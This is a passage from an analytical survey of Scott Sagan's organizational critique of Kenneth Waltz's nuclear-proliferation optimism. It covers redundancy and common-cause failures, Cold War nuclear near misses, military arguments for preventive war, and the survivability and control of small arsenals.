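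The US Air Force could claim some success by this standard. Around the time of the Cuban missile crisis, its bombers flew some 20 million miles on airborne alert without a reported accident. It is less clear how many organizations work as high reliability theory describes. *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World* found a gap between theory and practice even in air traffic control, one of the fields where the theory began. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) proposed going beyond both schools by treating safety as a property of the whole system.

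Reliability has two meanings for a nuclear force, and they can conflict. The weapons must fire promptly if the president orders it, and they must never fire otherwise. Crews who drill constantly for a fast launch get better at firing on order, but the drilling may also make a launch without an order more likely.

### How much redundancy helps

Back-up devices are attractive because they promise a very reliable system made from mediocre parts. Take two safeguards that each fail once in every 1,000 occasions on which they have to work. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail together is

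0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or once in a million occasions. Now let 5 per cent of each safeguard's failures come from a fault that disables both, for instance in a shared power supply. The chance of a joint failure becomes

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051,

or about once in 20,000. The pair is some fifty times less reliable than an engineer who assumed independence would think, and the common-cause failures account for nearly all the danger. A third safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared fault would disable it too. Reducing the shared portion from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would help much more, making joint failures more than four times rarer.

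Experience is a poor guide to which figure is right. An organization that has relied on the two safeguards 2,000 times without a joint failure may feel confident that they are independent, but even with the shared fault it had a 90 per cent chance of seeing no joint failures. It would do better to investigate each single failure and ask whether the same cause could have disabled the other safeguard. This works only if operators report single failures, and Sagan thought they often had good reason not to.

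Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles, discovered a fault of this kind in 1961. According to Mental Floss, it suddenly lost all the communication circuits of its warning network. Officers' trust in the many back-up circuits made the false alarm more convincing, because a total breakdown seemed impossible and a Soviet attack seemed the only explanation. Bomber crews started their engines and moved onto the runways. In fact, every circuit ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

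### Conflicting goals, blame and cover-up

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used formerly classified archives to test Perrow's theory and high-reliability theory against the record of US nuclear forces. Perrow had shown how accidents can happen even when everyone wants safety. Sagan added that people in large organizations often want other things more, such as higher output, a bigger unit or a promotion.

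These conflicts can undermine each of the high-reliability strategies. After an accident, an organization may add back-up devices mainly to show that it is doing something, or because they bring some unit more money and independence, even if they make the system harder to understand. Senior officers tend to blame operators, because this clears the officers themselves and firing a person is cheaper than changing a dangerous procedure. Operators know this and keep quiet about incidents when they can. Strong discipline and pride may also lead members to dismiss outside criticism and cover up mistakes.

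The National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, gives an example of such pride. Engineers at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, had devised sensors that would finish arming a missile's warhead only during launch, so that accidental movement on the ground was less likely to arm it. They tactlessly called the sensors "goofproofers", and Air Force officers told them that they had no "goof off" personnel.

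Sagan treated the American arsenal as a hard test for his pessimism. The United States had a highly professional military under strong civilian control, disciplined and intensively trained crews, and the money for the best safety devices. Everyone involved, from junior officers to the president, would have suffered in a nuclear war. High-reliability theory was therefore most likely to hold in the American case, and Sagan reasoned that any serious problems he found there would probably be worse in other countries. He later listed accident risks particular to new nuclear states.

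The test is hard only because the United States had unusually good motives and resources for avoiding accidents. It also had thousands of weapons, a warning network spanning continents and many forces on high alert. On Perrow's theory, such a system should have more accidents than a small one. A country with ten warheads in storage might have worse discipline and still be safer, so Sagan's findings do not automatically apply to it.

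### The near misses

At the start of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, SAC secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. The tenth, an Atlas intercontinental missile, was due for a test flight that week. *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), by Michael Krepon of Arms Control Wonk, quotes Sagan's account that the base launched it at 4 a.m. on 26 October without further orders from political leaders in Washington, who did not know about it. The alert and the test were both routine, but nobody responsible considered how they would look together. If Soviet intelligence had learned of the nine warheads, it might have taken the launch for the start of an attack. Krepon adds that the Soviet Union fortunately had no early-warning satellite in orbit at the time.

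Another routine operation went ahead at the height of the crisis because nobody thought to cancel it. A U-2 spy plane sampling the air for traces of Soviet nuclear tests strayed over Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, but it turned back before they fired.

At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers seriously violated safety rules by rigging their Minuteman missiles so they could launch them immediately on their own authority. According to The Independent, Sagan told a conference that someone later altered evidence in the investigation to keep higher authorities from finding out.

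Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer who became a researcher at Princeton, describes a weakness that lasted much longer. Until 1977, he writes, crews needed no outside code to unlock their missiles. The eight dials on the unlocking panel had to read 00000000, and crews normally left them that way. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman, but Blair cites its 1973 technical manual, which gives eight zeros as the normal setting.

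SAC closed this gap in a way that fits Sagan's picture of conflicting goals. It wanted to save money by using fewer crews, and it planned to make their heavier duties bearable by letting one officer sleep while the other kept watch. This weakened the rule that two people must always watch each other, so SAC introduced real unlocking codes to compensate. According to Blair, crews had been sleeping on duty all along, and the Air Force had ignored it.

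Blair also contrasts the Air Force's 1962 assurance that Minuteman safety was perfect with that year's crew checklist. The checklist covered an alarm after which a single error or further malfunction could start a countdown. Crews could then prevent a launch for about two hours and forty minutes by recalibrating the missile. After that, their only option was to park a truck on top of the silo and hope it would fall in and crush the missile when the lid opened.

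On 28 October 1962, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, warned the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) that a nuclear attack would strike Tampa, Florida, at 9.02 a.m. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Attack on Tampa* explains that a simulation tape was playing just as a satellite appeared on the instruments. Sagan writes that controllers discovered the mistake only when the expected explosion did not occur. Three days earlier, a guard at a warning centre in Duluth, Minnesota, had shot at a bear climbing the fence, mistaking it for an intruder. His alarm triggered the wrong signal at an air base in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to their aircraft thinking war might have begun. An official drove onto the runway to stop them.

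A tape caused another false alarm 17 years later, on 9 November 1979. According to press reports collected by the National Security Archive, a NORAD staff member mistakenly loaded an exercise tape, and the system reported a Soviet attack. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, took the call in the middle of the night. He did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* records another false alert a month before, when a radar in Oregon mistook an object in space for a missile from a submarine.

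At Thule, in Greenland, a safeguard could itself have caused a false alarm. In the late 1950s the United States built a radar station there to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic, and SAC planned to launch its vulnerable bombers on warning. But if the radar link went dead, SAC would not know whether the equipment had failed or a Soviet bomb had destroyed the station. NORAD therefore installed sensors that would report a nuclear explosion. SAC also wanted its own information, so it kept a B-52 circling above the base to see whether the station was still there.

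The bombers carried hydrogen bombs because SAC had drawn the planes from its airborne alert force. Nobody at the Pentagon or SAC headquarters had imagined that a bomber might crash and one of its bombs might explode. Such an explosion near the station could have cut the radar link, set off the sensors and silenced the aircraft at the same moment. SAC would then have received three apparently independent confirmations of a Soviet attack, all caused by its own accident.

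One of the bombers crashed near Thule in January 1968. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. Civilian officials cancelled the airborne alert that year, yet SAC still planned to fly armed B-52s over the station in future crises. An unarmed aircraft could have watched the station just as well, so the danger came from how SAC had organized the flights, not from redundancy itself.

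Sagan found that the military had not changed the relevant procedures after the incidents at Vandenberg, Malmstrom and NORAD. Commanders repeated many of the same risky operations when the United States put its nuclear forces on alert during the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973.

### What a near miss proves

None of these events led to war, and neither did the missile that India accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* acknowledges that there has never been an unintended nuclear explosion. Tertrais's *“On the brink”—really?* (2017) examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents, and concluded that the people in charge had nearly always been careful and that the world had not repeatedly been on the brink of nuclear war. Patricia Lewis and colleagues at Chatham House, a research institute in London, had come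 to the opposite view in 2014, that the world had been lucky and that individuals had several times prevented disaster by ignoring protocol.

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents but does not rate how close each came to war, since experts disagree. In one, during the Cuban crisis, American forces dropped depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In some accounts, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and his fellow officer Vasili Arkhipov refused to allow the launch. In others, Arkhipov only helped to calm Savitsky down, and the submarine was never close to firing.

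The near misses differ in what stopped each error and whether it would work again. The Tampa alarm ended because NORAD waited to see whether the missile would land. A country with a survivable force can wait more safely, so this case supports Waltz's emphasis on secure weapons about as much as it supports Sagan. The Vandenberg launch is more worrying, because no American safeguard could have corrected a Soviet misreading of it. At Malmstrom, officers had just broken the rules, and the main safeguard left was their own judgment.

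The absence of nuclear war since 1945 limits how dangerous the average incident can have been. Baum and colleagues list 59 incidents apart from the Second World War. If each had carried an independent 5 per cent chance of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding nuclear war in all of them would have been only about 5 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance each, it would have been about 55 per cent, so the record is compatible with that figure. But at the list's rate of slightly less than one incident a year, a 1 per cent chance each time would mean a nuclear war about every 120 years on average. The calculation is crude because it treats very different incidents as alike and omits any that governments have kept secret.

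Perrow's work on industrial disasters helps explain why close calls can be common while catastrophes are rare. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 domestic chemical releases over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None had the same result, because other conditions were missing. An accidental nuclear war also needs several conditions at once, such as a false warning, a crisis that makes it believable and leaders who act before checking. Many years without war are therefore weak evidence that dangerous errors are rare. Equally, an alarming error may have been several steps from war. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* goes further, arguing that nobody really knows why there has never been a thermonuclear war.

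Sagan's evidence is strongest on what organizations did after the near misses. High-reliability theory predicts that a good organization will report its errors and correct them. The altered evidence at Malmstrom and the unchanged procedures contradict this, regardless of how close the incidents came to causing a war. The superpowers did learn some lessons, mostly at higher levels. After 1962 they set up a direct line of communication and tightened control of their weapons.

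The cases also weaken Powell's view that leaders choose how much risk to run, since Kennedy could not allow for a missile launch he had not heard about. *The unbearable lightness of luck* argues that overconfidence in the ability to control nuclear weapons is itself dangerous.

A 2012 critique of Sagan in the journal International Relations accepted that luck had helped to prevent war in 1962, but questioned the lessons he drew. It argued that fear of nuclear war had clearly restrained the leaders on both sides, so a future war was more likely to start by accident than by deliberate aggression, and that such an accident will happen sooner or later as long as rival states keep nuclear weapons. Sagan wanted to make existing arsenals safer and to persuade other countries not to want the bomb. The critique warned that these policies work against each other and might raise the risk of war. It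 argued that when the United States announced an $85 billion upgrade of its arsenal in 2010, other governments saw that it intended to keep its weapons indefinitely and became harder to persuade. The only lasting solution, on this view, is a world government strong enough to prevent states from secretly rearming.

Any constant yearly risk of war eventually adds up to near certainty, but how soon depends on the size of the risk. A 1 per cent chance each year amounts to a 63 per cent chance over a century, whereas a 0.01 per cent chance each year amounts to only 1 per cent. If better safety practices could achieve even part of that reduction, they would be worth having until there is a world government.

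The critique is also more convincing about new missiles than about safety measures. In "More Will Be Worse", Sagan urged the United States and Russia to become more like some of the newest nuclear states by keeping very few weapons, storing components apart from the missiles, and putting civilians in control of the warheads. In Perrow's terms, these changes would loosen the coupling, since a false alarm could not lead to a launch within minutes. They would also slow retaliation, which a government that feared a disarming strike would be reluctant to accept.

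## The exchange of 1994 and 1995 on preventive war and survivable forces

Sagan's case against Waltz went well beyond accidents. In "The Perils of Proliferation," published in the journal International Security in spring 1994, he argued that armed forces, left to themselves, are inclined to attack rising rivals and slow to protect their own weapons. A year later he and Waltz published revised versions of their essays in a joint book, where each also replied to the other.

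By then, other scholars besides Waltz favored some spread of nuclear weapons. *More Will Be Worse*, the book version of Sagan's article, names John Mearsheimer, who thought the world would be safer if Germany, Ukraine and Japan had nuclear weapons. It also names Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and William Riker, who wanted the weapons to spread selectively to states with nuclear-armed enemies. Critics had mostly objected that deterrence might fail in particular regions. Sagan wanted a general theory to oppose Waltz's, and he built it from the study of organizations.

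### What states should do and what they will do

Waltz expects new nuclear states to take good care of their weapons because they have "every incentive to do so". Sagan agrees that they have this incentive. His main objection is that Waltz assumes real states will do what a rational state should do.

A government depends on large organizations to inform it and to carry out its orders. Organization theorists call the rationality of such organizations "bounded". They cannot weigh every option, so they follow routines, often accept the first option that seems good enough, and look for information where they have looked before. They may also pursue a narrow target until they forget its purpose. Their parts also have different goals. Perrow observed that sales and production conflict in every firm, and Sagan thinks the same is true of a missile crew and its headquarters, or an air force and the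 general staff. A military service can rationally pursue its own budget and independence and still harm the country.

Strong civilian control can correct these tendencies, but Sagan expected many future nuclear states to lack it. Some would have military governments. In others, civilian rulers who feared a coup would promote officers for loyalty rather than competence.

Sagan also listed different requirements for stable deterrence. First, a state that already has nuclear weapons must not start a preventive war against a rival that is still building them. Both sides must then develop second-strike forces, and neither arsenal may be prone to accidental or unauthorized use. The owner of a small force could meet all three of Waltz's 1981 requirements itself, but it depends on its enemies not to start a preventive war.

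Sagan's list does not separately include Waltz's requirement that a force must not depend on hasty firing. Knopf (2002), in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, suggests why it may not need to: a state whose weapons can survive an attack does not have to fire them on a warning that may be false. Conversely, officers who already plan to launch on warning may see little point in making the weapons survivable.

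### Why officers might favour preventive war

Waltz thought preventive war was unlikely both before and after a rival gets its first nuclear weapons. Before the rival has them, an attacker need not fear nuclear retaliation, but the victim can rebuild, so the attacker must be ready to strike again or occupy the country. Waltz called either course forbiddingly difficult. Once the rival has even a rudimentary nuclear force, the attacker risks severe punishment. Waltz also doubted that soldiers are more eager than civilians to use force in a crisis.

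Sagan accepts that this last point may be true of military interventions in general. When China entered the Korean War in late 1950, President Truman's senior military and civilian advisers both recommended against using the atomic bomb in Korea. But Sagan argues that preventive war is different, and he gives five reasons why officers should find it more attractive than civilians do. First, the military attracts and trains people who tend to think that war is inevitable in the long run, and who therefore prefer to fight it while they can still win. Second, officers learn to define victory as the defeat of enemy forces, so they give less weight to diplomatic, moral and domestic drawbacks. Third, they like offensive and decisive operations, which let them follow their own plans under conditions they control. Fourth, they plan one step at a time, so they focus on the coming war rather than its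 aftermath. Fifth, they regard the postwar world as the politicians' job.

These reasons overlap, and most of them amount to overestimating the chance of a later war or underestimating the price of an early one. If peace costs nothing, attacking now looks better than waiting when

chance of war later > (cost of war now) / (cost of war later).

This is Ellsberg's critical risk, applied to a war expected in some years rather than an enemy strike expected within hours. Suppose war now would do 10 units of harm and a later war against a stronger rival would do 50. Attacking now then makes sense only if the chance of the later war is above 20 per cent. A general who thinks that war is nearly certain will want to attack, and a president who puts the chance at 10 per cent will want to wait. If the president also counts the burden of governing a ruined enemy and puts the harm from war now at 30 units,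 the threshold rises to 60 per cent. Waltz's rule that nobody attacks a nuclear state unless success is assured depends on peace being the alternative to war, so it does not apply to someone who no longer expects peace.

### American plans against the Soviet Union

Some American civilians called for preventive war while Truman was president, including the mathematician John von Neumann and the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews. But Sagan found that within the government, military officers were its main and most persistent advocates. In September 1945 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wrote in a top-secret report that the country could not allow an enemy to strike the first blow once it was evident that hostile forces were gathering. That is closer to a pre-emptive strike than to preventive war, but later proposals called more clearly for preventive war.

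In 1950 Truman publicly rejected preventive war as a weapon of dictators. NSC-68, a policy paper written for the National Security Council that April, argued that a preventive atomic attack would probably not make the Kremlin surrender or stop it from dominating most of Europe and Asia. It added that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant, as would the allies whose help Washington would need afterwards. In September Truman dismissed Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, for advocating preventive war to the press. Other generals sympathized with the idea but kept their views private.

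Officers argued again for preventive war under Eisenhower, when the Soviet Union had had the bomb for four years. General Nathan Twining of the Air Force warned the Joint Chiefs in August 1953 that the country would soon depend for its survival on "the whims of a small group of proven barbarians". If other measures failed before then, he wanted the armed forces ready for decisions that might involve general war. Project Control, an Air War College study, proposed taking over Soviet airspace and threatening massive bombing unless Moscow withdrew its troops from Eastern Europe and gave up its alliance with China. A study group of the Joint Chiefs favoured deliberately bringing on a war in the near future. The Joint Chiefs themselves were more restrained, but in November 1954 their chairman, Admiral Arthur Radford, told the National Security Council that the Chiefs could "guarantee" a good outcome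 only if war came before the Soviet Union had plenty of atomic weapons.

According to Sagan, Eisenhower had no moral objection to preventive war. He doubted that war was inevitable, because American weapons deterred the Soviet Union and containment might eventually bring down its government from within. He was also appalled by what would follow a successful attack. "Gain such a victory, and what do you do with it?" he asked a group of officers in June 1954, describing a ruined territory that stretched from the Elbe to Vladivostok. He therefore thought a later war less likely, and an early one worse, than the officers did.

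Both presidents refused, and Sagan does not claim that the United States came close to attacking, so the outcome supports Waltz. Eisenhower's question also resembles Waltz's own argument that an attacker would have to occupy the country. But none of the reasons Sagan reports for the refusals is fear of Soviet bombs falling on American cities. If a rudimentary arsenal were enough to remove the temptation to attack, the discussion of preventive war should have ended soon after the first Soviet test in 1949, but it went on for another five years. Waltz could answer that the Soviet Union could not yet deliver many bombs to American cities. The Joint Chiefs' study group seems to have agreed, since it described the real menace to the continental United States as still to come. That answer would reconcile the case with Waltz's theory, but it also means that a state can have nuclear weapons for years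 before they give it the protection he described.

### China in the 1960s and Pakistan in 1965

In the early 1960s American officials considered destroying China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb. The Joint Chiefs thought a conventional strike was feasible but also recommended considering nuclear weapons. Senior State Department officials expected a nuclear China to remain weak and cautious, and thought an unprovoked attack would damage America's reputation. These positions match Sagan's division between soldiers and civilians, but civilians in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations even asked Moscow to join an attack, or at least to stand aside. Moscow refused, and fear of Soviet retaliation became a key reason for dropping the idea.

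In 1969 the Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear facilities. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought several times on their border, and the Soviet military prepared for a possible strike with an air force alert and mock bombing runs against targets built to look like Chinese nuclear facilities. The Politburo did not approve the plan. Sagan attributes this at least partly to the United States putting its nuclear forces on alert, which raised the risk that it would oppose an attack.

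China had tested its first bomb five years earlier, so 1969 is a direct test of whether a small and vulnerable arsenal invites preventive war. According to Knopf, the political scientist David Karl argued that this should have been an easy case for the pessimists, yet their prediction failed. Karl is right about the result, but the cause is less clear. If the American alert made the difference, China's own weapons were not solely responsible for preventing an attack, and other new nuclear states cannot count on similar help from a superpower.

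Sagan's only example of a preventive war that took place comes from Pakistan. In autumn 1962 senior officers urged President Ayub Khan, himself a soldier, to attack India while its army was fighting China, and he declined. In September 1965 his government did go to war, hoping to take Kashmir before India completed an expected military build-up. The war supports Sagan's claim that "better now than later" reasoning can prevail where the army governs, but the support is limited because Ayub ran the same kind of government when he declined to attack in 1962. The war is not evidence against nuclear deterrence, since neither country had nuclear weapons.

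Sagan also worried about Iran, where the army and the Revolutionary Guards had practised using chemical weapons offensively although the central government apparently favoured a more defensive doctrine. This suggests that armed forces may develop their own ideas about unconventional weapons, but it is only indirect evidence that they would favour preventive war.

The more a small arsenal protects its owner, the more the owner's enemies gain by acting before it exists, whether or not soldiers push for war. The National Interest quotes Waltz as writing that if the United States had thought in 1990 that Iraq might have a few bombs, it would have had to respond to the invasion of Kuwait differently, perhaps with only an embargo. If so, Iraq's rivals had an excellent reason to stop it from getting those bombs. If Waltz is right about what happens after a state gets the bomb, the years before are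 therefore more dangerous, unless he is also right that striking early achieves little.

An enemy may not know whether a state already has a nuclear weapon. As Knopf points out, a state close to its first weapon has good reason to hide its progress, and a hidden weapon cannot deter anyone. He cites the historian Avner Cohen's finding that Israel apparently assembled two improvised bombs just before the war of June 1967, when both Egypt and American intelligence thought it had none. If the Arab armies had done better, they might have provoked retaliation with weapons they did not know about.

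### Why armed forces might leave their weapons exposed

Waltz wrote, "Nuclear forces are seldom delicate because no state wants delicate forces." Sagan was puzzled that Waltz could be so sure of this and also think the superpowers had built far more weapons than they needed. Waltz blamed that excess on "decades of fuzzy thinking" inside the two countries. Sagan asked why fuzzy thinking should always produce too much security and never too little.

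Knopf suggests that Waltz could resolve the inconsistency by explaining the huge arsenals as a rational response by leaders who feared that deterrence would fail and wanted to be able to destroy as many enemy weapons as possible if it did. But this explanation creates a problem for Waltz's argument, because new nuclear states may rationally want the same ability and will then threaten one another's small forces.

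Sagan expected a military organization left to itself to neglect survivability for five reasons:

- concrete shelters and missile trains use up money that the service would rather spend on more missiles and aircraft;
- protecting weapons often calls for new missions and new units, which the established ones resist;
- officers who expect to strike first, or to launch on warning, see no need for weapons that can ride out an attack;
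- fixed routines leave patterns, or "signatures", from which enemy intelligence can find hidden units;
- organizations tend to learn only after failures, so a service may not discover that its weapons are exposed until someone attacks them.

More money would solve few of these problems. A rich country could afford both shelters and missiles, but its officers might still prefer more missiles.

### Bombers, submarines and civilian pressure

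The United States could afford survivable forces, but its armed forces still resisted the changes needed to protect them. In the mid-1950s, Strategic Air Command (SAC) planned to send its bombers in a crisis to overseas bases around the edge of the Soviet Union, where a surprise attack could destroy them. The plan followed habits from the Second World War, when nobody had threatened the bases of American long-range bombers. Air Force rules increased the danger by crowding the facilities at each base together to save on pipes, utilities and roads. When RAND analysts led by Wohlstetter pointed out the danger, SAC officers feared outside interference and embarrassment in front of Congress. The plans changed only after the analysts bypassed SAC and briefed the Air Force's leaders.

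The Navy's leaders were just as reluctant about Polaris, the missile that gave the United States its most secure weapons. They feared it would take money from traditional naval programmes, and they wanted SAC to pay for it. Many submariners thought submarines existed to sink ships. Polaris's supporters inside the Navy eventually turned to the Killian Committee, a group of civilian outsiders, for an endorsement.

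Sagan also cites the Air Force's slow start on intercontinental missiles. In 1956 General Curtis LeMay still ranked them sixth among the service's priorities, behind four new aircraft and a cruise missile. This is good evidence that the Air Force was attached to bombers but weaker evidence that it neglected survivability, because the earliest intercontinental missiles were easy targets.

The United States ended up with secure forces in all three cases, and a defender of Waltz can say that his theory predicts this. On this view, a state is more than its armed forces, and civilians made the military do what the national interest required. Sagan answers that the theory leaves out the civilians who brought this about. He says he does not know whether or when the Navy would have built a large missile submarine force without them. We can therefore learn little from the American cases about whether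 a state governed by its army would end up with secure weapons.

### Patterns that gave hidden weapons away

The Soviet Union badly wanted to keep its missiles in Cuba secret in 1962. But its construction crews built the sites as they did at home, with air defence batteries laid out in a Star of David and recognizable slash marks on the missile pads, and American analysts identified them from the air. The Americans also identified missile silos in the Soviet Union by their layout. Each had three security fences and an entry road with unusually wide curves to accommodate long missiles. The fences protected the warheads from thieves and saboteurs, but they also helped the Americans find the silos.

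Hidden sites can be far less secure than one would expect from their number if they are built to a routine pattern. Suppose a state hides ten warheads at ten sites, and an enemy has an independent 50 per cent chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all ten is about one in a thousand. If the sites all look alike, and knowing the pattern raises the chance for each to 95 per cent, the chance of finding all ten rises to about 60 per cent. One careless building standard can therefore lead to a common-cause failure, as the spy with a list can, because it makes every site easier to find.

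Waltz has a strong reply, which is that an enemy who has found ten sites does not know whether there is an eleventh of a different design, and may fail to destroy some of the ten. He again used the example of Cuba, where, in words that The National Interest quotes, retaliation by the few missiles an air strike might miss "was unacceptable to us". Sagan's examples show that intelligence services often find hidden weapons, but they do not show an attacker confident of having found every one.

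The case of the Soviet submarine cable is harder for Waltz to explain. According to *More Will Be Worse*, in the early 1970s the American submarine Halibut tapped an underwater cable in the Sea of Okhotsk that led to the missile submarine base at Petropavlovsk. The Soviet Navy had left many messages unencrypted because it thought those waters were safe from spies. A sign it had put up on the beach, telling fishermen not to anchor near the cable, made the cable easy to find. The Americans learned when and where the submarines patrolled in the Pacific, and kept an attack submarine behind each one. The Soviet General Staff kept using the line until an American spy told Moscow about the operation.

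Waltz's argument relies on the attacker's doubts, and here the attacker had lost many of them while the defender still felt safe. The tap did not expose the Soviet Union to a disarming strike, because the Soviets also had many land-based missiles. A state that kept its ten warheads on two or three submarines would have had no other warheads to fall back on. The case undermines Waltz's belief that a small force is easy to keep secure, though not his claim about outcomes, since no attack followed.

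### China's long wait

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 but, by Sagan's account, did not have a confident second-strike force until the early 1980s. It deployed mobile and concealed intermediate-range missiles in 1980, intercontinental missiles in 1981 and submarine missiles over the next two years. Technical problems and the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution partly explain the delay, which continued despite Soviet threats in 1969. Sagan also blames the Second Artillery, which ran the missiles and kept asking for more but did not try on its own to make the existing ones safer from attack. Good camouflage and cave bases came only after Mao Zedong approved a report from a weapons institute in 1975. The navy's missile programme had a lower priority than the land-based one, which Sagan links to the political influence of the traditional army.

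Sixteen years is a long time for China to have remained vulnerable if secure forces are easy to build. If other new nuclear states took as long, and one joined every five years, about three would be vulnerable at any time. China's delay counts heavily against Waltz's account of how new nuclear states behave. It is also some of the best evidence for his claim that small arsenals deter attack, because the Soviet Union was hostile and had a far larger arsenal, yet never attacked during those years. Waltz had said in 1981 that locating virtually all of China's weapons was not good enough for an attacker, and Soviet leaders may well have thought so too. Sagan cannot show that China's delay changed what the Soviet Union did.

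### Egypt's airfields and North Korea's waste store

Only one of Sagan's survivability cases ends in a successful disarming strike, and it involved conventional aircraft. In 1967 Egypt had more than twice as many bombers and fighters as Israel, and President Nasser said publicly that fear of them deterred Israel from war. During the crisis the Egyptian air force parked most of its aircraft wing tip to wing tip, which made them easier both to launch and to hit. Each day it kept fighters in the air and its bases on alert at dawn, when it thought an attack most likely, and stood down at 7.30. The Israelis had noticed this routine and attacked at 7.45, when the patrols had landed to refuel and the pilots were at breakfast. They destroyed nearly the whole force within hours.

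The attack is strong evidence that a sensible precaution, repeated daily, can reveal to an enemy when to strike. It does not show that Israel would have taken the same risk against nuclear weapons. Waltz's whole argument depends on how much more damage a few surviving bombers can do when they carry nuclear weapons. Egypt's could have done Israel limited harm, but with nuclear weapons they could have destroyed its cities.

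North Korea made a mistake like that of the Soviet crews in Cuba. In the early 1990s it apparently tried to hide nuclear waste at its Yongbyon reactor site that might have revealed a weapons programme. Its engineers, trained by Soviet specialists, had copied the Soviet design for waste stores so closely that American intelligence recognized the pattern of round and square holes in the concrete. Sagan took this as a sign that North Korea might also struggle to hide actual weapons. But warheads are harder to find than a fixed building with a known shape, because they can be moved by truck. The discovery revealed the programme but not the location of any bomb. It matters more for preventive war, because a rival that detects a programme early has time to attack it.

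### Exceptions to a rule that usually holds

No state launched a preventive war or a disarming strike in the cases that involved nuclear weapons. Knopf accepts that this puts Waltz ahead by the usual standards of social science. He thinks Sagan made his position look weaker by presenting it as a rival theory, because a rival theory has to predict most cases better than Waltz's does. Organizational bias may instead explain the few cases in which states depart from their generally sensible behaviour. Peter Feaver, another pessimist, remarked that a theory of deterrence that was right 99.5 per cent of the time would belong in a hall of fame, but that the remaining half per cent would still matter enormously.

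Sagan makes a bolder claim, that military biases and routines will lead to failures of deterrence. Knopf takes this to mean that deterrence will fail at some point, not in every crisis. The evidence offered in 1994 and 1995 does not establish this. It shows that governments reached safe outcomes later than Waltz expected, or with help that his theory does not mention: a president who asked what to do with a victory, a committee that backed Polaris, perhaps an American alert in 1969. Whether new nuclear states can repeat the good record of the Cold War may depend on whether they have similar help.

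Knopf also found a gap in the requirement that Waltz and Sagan shared. In the 2002 edition of their book, Waltz dismissed the benefit of a first strike as trivial for an attacker who would lose six cities in return. Knopf replied that a leader convinced the enemy is about to attack may see a choice between losing six cities and losing twelve, which is the same logic as Ellsberg's critical risk. A strike that destroyed half or two-thirds of an enemy's 10 or 20 weapons might then look attractive, even though the attacker expected retaliation from the rest.

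In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz had avoided relying on rationality and instead compared states to firms in a market, where some do well and others copy them or "fall by the wayside". Sagan accepted this and thought many nuclear states would behave sensibly. But while a market survives the bankruptcy of a badly run firm, a badly run nuclear state may fall by the wayside by using its weapons.

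Sagan doubted that outsiders could help much. Washington could encourage civilian control of the military, but he expected less success in the countries that most needed it. It could also share warning systems and advice on protecting missiles, which would address Waltz's first requirement, but American officials would fear appearing to approve of the new arsenal. The new nuclear state's officers would also have reason to decline, since discussing how to hide their weapons would reveal weaknesses to the Americans.

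## Whether small arsenals are easier to control, from 1994 onwards

Most of the near misses Sagan documented involved a huge American arsenal on high alert, and several scholars argued against him in the 1990s that a small arsenal would be easier to control. The strength of their argument depends less on the number of warheads than on when a government gives them to its military.

### Always and never

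In *Beyond the Rubicon*, Arceneaux (2019) calls the conflict between firing reliably on order and never firing without one the "always/never dilemma". An enemy can defeat "always" by destroying the weapons or by decapitation, which means killing the leaders or cutting their communications so that no order to retaliate arrives. "Never" can fail through an accident or through an officer who fires without permission. In *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, Arceneaux notes that such an officer may be about to lose his weapons to advancing enemy troops, and may not be a rebel.

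Most remedies for one half of the dilemma make the other half worse, as Wohlstetter had seen with alerts and dispersal. Keeping weapons assembled saves time but removes a barrier to mistakes. Predelegation lets officers retaliate after their leaders have been killed, but also when they wrongly believe their leaders are dead. Many states fit coded locks, known as permissive action links, to stop a crew from firing on its own. These locks may also prevent the crew from retaliating if everyone who knows the code has been killed.

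Feaver distinguished assertive control, where political leaders keep the weapons and the decision to use them, from delegative control, where commanders have both. Arceneaux thinks this neglects timing, because every government must at some point before a strike hand the weapons to the soldiers who deliver them. Narang, in *A New Framework for Thinking about Regional NC3*, likewise asks when states give up the ability to use the weapons, regardless of who has the authority. Ability and authority can be separate, as at Malmstrom in 1962, when officers gave themselves the ability to launch missiles they had no authority to launch.

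### Sagan's five reasons

Waltz had asked why new nuclear states should have more trouble controlling their weapons than the old ones did. Sagan gave five reasons in *More Will Be Worse*. The first was that poor countries may have to keep crude bomb designs for longer. After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors found that Iraq's design packed so much weapon-grade uranium into the core that the bomb would always have been close to going off. One inspector said that a rifle bullet might set it off, and that he would not want to be nearby if it fell off a desk. Iraq never built this bomb, and its engineers might have improved the design first. But a state in a hurry might build a bomb without such improvements, and having only one would not make it much safer to handle.

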